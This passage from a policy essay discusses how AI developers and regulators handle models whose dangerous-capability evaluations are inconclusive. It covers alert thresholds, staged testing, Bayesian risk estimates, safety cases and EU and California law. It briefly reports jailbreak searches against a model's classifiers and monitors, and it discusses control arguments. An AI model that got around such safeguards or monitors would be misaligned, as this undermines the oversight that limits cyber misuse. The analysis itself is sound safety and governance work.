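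A restriction can do harm even when the verdict is right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rates Critical, to selected customers in November 2026. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), 588 of them previously unknown. If nobody could use such a model, defenders would find many of these flaws later, perhaps after attackers did. An estimate of *L* should subtract that loss from the harm that safeguards prevent.

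Presuming that an unclassified system has a dangerous capability is less of a burden when a programme lets approved users use the system. On balance, this presumption seems justified for systems near a threshold for catastrophic harm, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights. It is much harder to justify for systems far below the threshold, or for capabilities whose misuse would cause limited and reversible damage.

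### Early warnings and further tests

A company can avoid some difficult decisions by acting before a model reaches the real threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend building safety margins into thresholds because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Google's alert threshold is one such margin.

The margin should depend on how uncertain the measurement is and how much the model might improve before the next test. Suppose the real threshold is 80 points, and measured scores vary around a system's true level with a standard error of 5 points. If the company acts only on scores of 80 or more, it will miss a system exactly at the threshold half the time. If it acts at 72, it will miss such a system only about 5% of the time. If further training could add 6 points before the next test, it should act at 66. Acting at lower scores causes more false alarms. With a cutoff of 72, a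 system whose true level is 70 would trigger one about a third of the time.

A company that sets an alert threshold agrees in advance to study more closely or restrict any system that reaches it, such as one that scores 74. The definition of the capability stays the same, so the system may still be undetermined. This works only if scores rise gradually as systems approach the real threshold. If every system scores zero until one suddenly succeeds, the test provides no early warning.

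Closer study usually means further tests. The Frontier Model Forum describes a possible sequence that starts by comparing the new model with one already assessed. If the comparison is inconclusive, evaluators can run a bottleneck assessment, which tests the model for specific skills that experts think attackers lack. The last stage is a threat simulation, in which people or models attempt a substantial part of the harmful activity under safe conditions. A simulation costs more than the earlier stages, but it doesn't depend on evaluators having identified the right bottlenecks.

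Further testing is the best response when a good test is available, but the company still needs a default while the test runs. OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August and reached its verdict 25 days later. The final test may also be inconclusive, as the trial with novices in a biology laboratory was. The worked example assumes that a further test has a 90% chance of correctly classifying systems that have already proved difficult to classify, which is probably too optimistic.

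### Probabilities instead of a yes-or-no verdict

A more radical proposal is to estimate risk instead of reducing the evidence to a yes or no. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that many existing cyber thresholds rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios and have weak links to empirical evidence. They propose estimating risk with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each point is an uncertain variable and arrows connect variables that depend on each other. For each variable, the analyst specifies the probability of each value, given the values of the variables that point to it. When new evidence arrives, the analyst can recalculate the other probabilities.

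A small network for a cyber range could have three variables: whether the system is capable, whether elicitation was good, and whether the system passed. Suppose there is a 20% chance beforehand that the system is capable and a 70% chance that elicitation was good. A capable system passes 90% of the time with good elicitation and 30% of the time with poor elicitation. An incapable system passes 2% of the time either way, for example by finding a shortcut. If the system fails, the probability that it is capable falls from 20% to:

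(0.2 × 0.28) / (0.2 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.98) ≈ 6.7%

The 0.28 is the chance that a capable system fails, averaged over good and poor elicitation. The probability that the system is capable despite failing rises to about 15% if the evaluators later learn that elicitation was poor, and falls to about 2.5% if they learn that it was good. A reduction sentence that requires good elicitation would leave the system unclassified if elicitation was poor, but the network would still give the evaluators an estimate they can use.

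Somebody still has to choose the probability at which safeguards apply. If *L* is nine times *K*, the cut-off is 10%, so this system would need safeguards after a failure with poor elicitation but not after a failure with good elicitation. The decision also depends on the starting probability. If it were 5% instead of 20%, the failure with poor elicitation would leave a probability of 3.6%, and the system would not need safeguards. Two experts who agree on every test result could therefore still disagree about the decision, but they could identify which number caused the disagreement.

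Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, breaking the risk into parts such as how convincing the messages are, how well attackers can personalise them, how many they can send and how well countermeasures work. They don't claim to have found a definitive threshold. The method seems most useful for thresholds based on expected harm, since evaluators have to combine many kinds of evidence to estimate that harm anyway. For rare catastrophes, many of the probabilities would be expert guesses, so a precise result could give a false impression of accuracy.

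### Making the developer prove that the risk is acceptable

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument developers can use. An inability argument is that the system lacks dangerous capabilities, a control argument is that safeguards would prevent harm even if the system had those capabilities, and an alignment argument is that the system is unlikely to attempt harm.

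If the developer has to make a convincing case before it can proceed, uncertainty counts against release. This differs from presuming that a capability is present, because the developer doesn't have to establish whether the system has it. The developer can't argue that an unclassified system lacks the capability, but it can argue that its safeguards would be sufficient even if the system turned out to have it.

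OpenAI's reasons for releasing Astra are largely of this kind. In tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on cyber requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested the classifiers and monitors around the model, and estimated that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used 200,000 GPU-hours. Four outside organisations also searched for jailbreaks, and none found one that met OpenAI's severity criteria. This evidence supports controlled access to Astra, but it would be almost irrelevant to publishing the weights, because people who downloaded them could remove the safeguards. A developer that wanted to publish the weights of an unclassified model would therefore have very little to base a safety case on.

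Placing the burden of proof on the developer means little if the developer also judges the proof. Seven of the 12 companies in the review by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on internal audit. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company could write a long safety case, accept it and release the model without anyone independent having the power to object.

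### Legal duties after an inconclusive evaluation

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the Code of Practice, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for limitations in its assessment, such as inadequate elicitation.

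Under the Code, an inconclusive evaluation is not enough by itself to justify going ahead. It doesn't automatically prohibit release either, because the developer can argue that its safeguards keep the risk acceptable. This is close to a safety-case rule, but the developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains them to the AI Office. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

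California's SB 53 sets no default for unclassified systems. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a company that has promised to apply safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability has to do so. A company whose framework doesn't cover inconclusive results has much more freedom in handling them.

The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that said an unclassified model lacked a dangerous capability might therefore have to show that it had good grounds for saying so. But California's approach gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a regulator can more easily prove that a company broke a precise promise than that it failed to do what was "appropriate".
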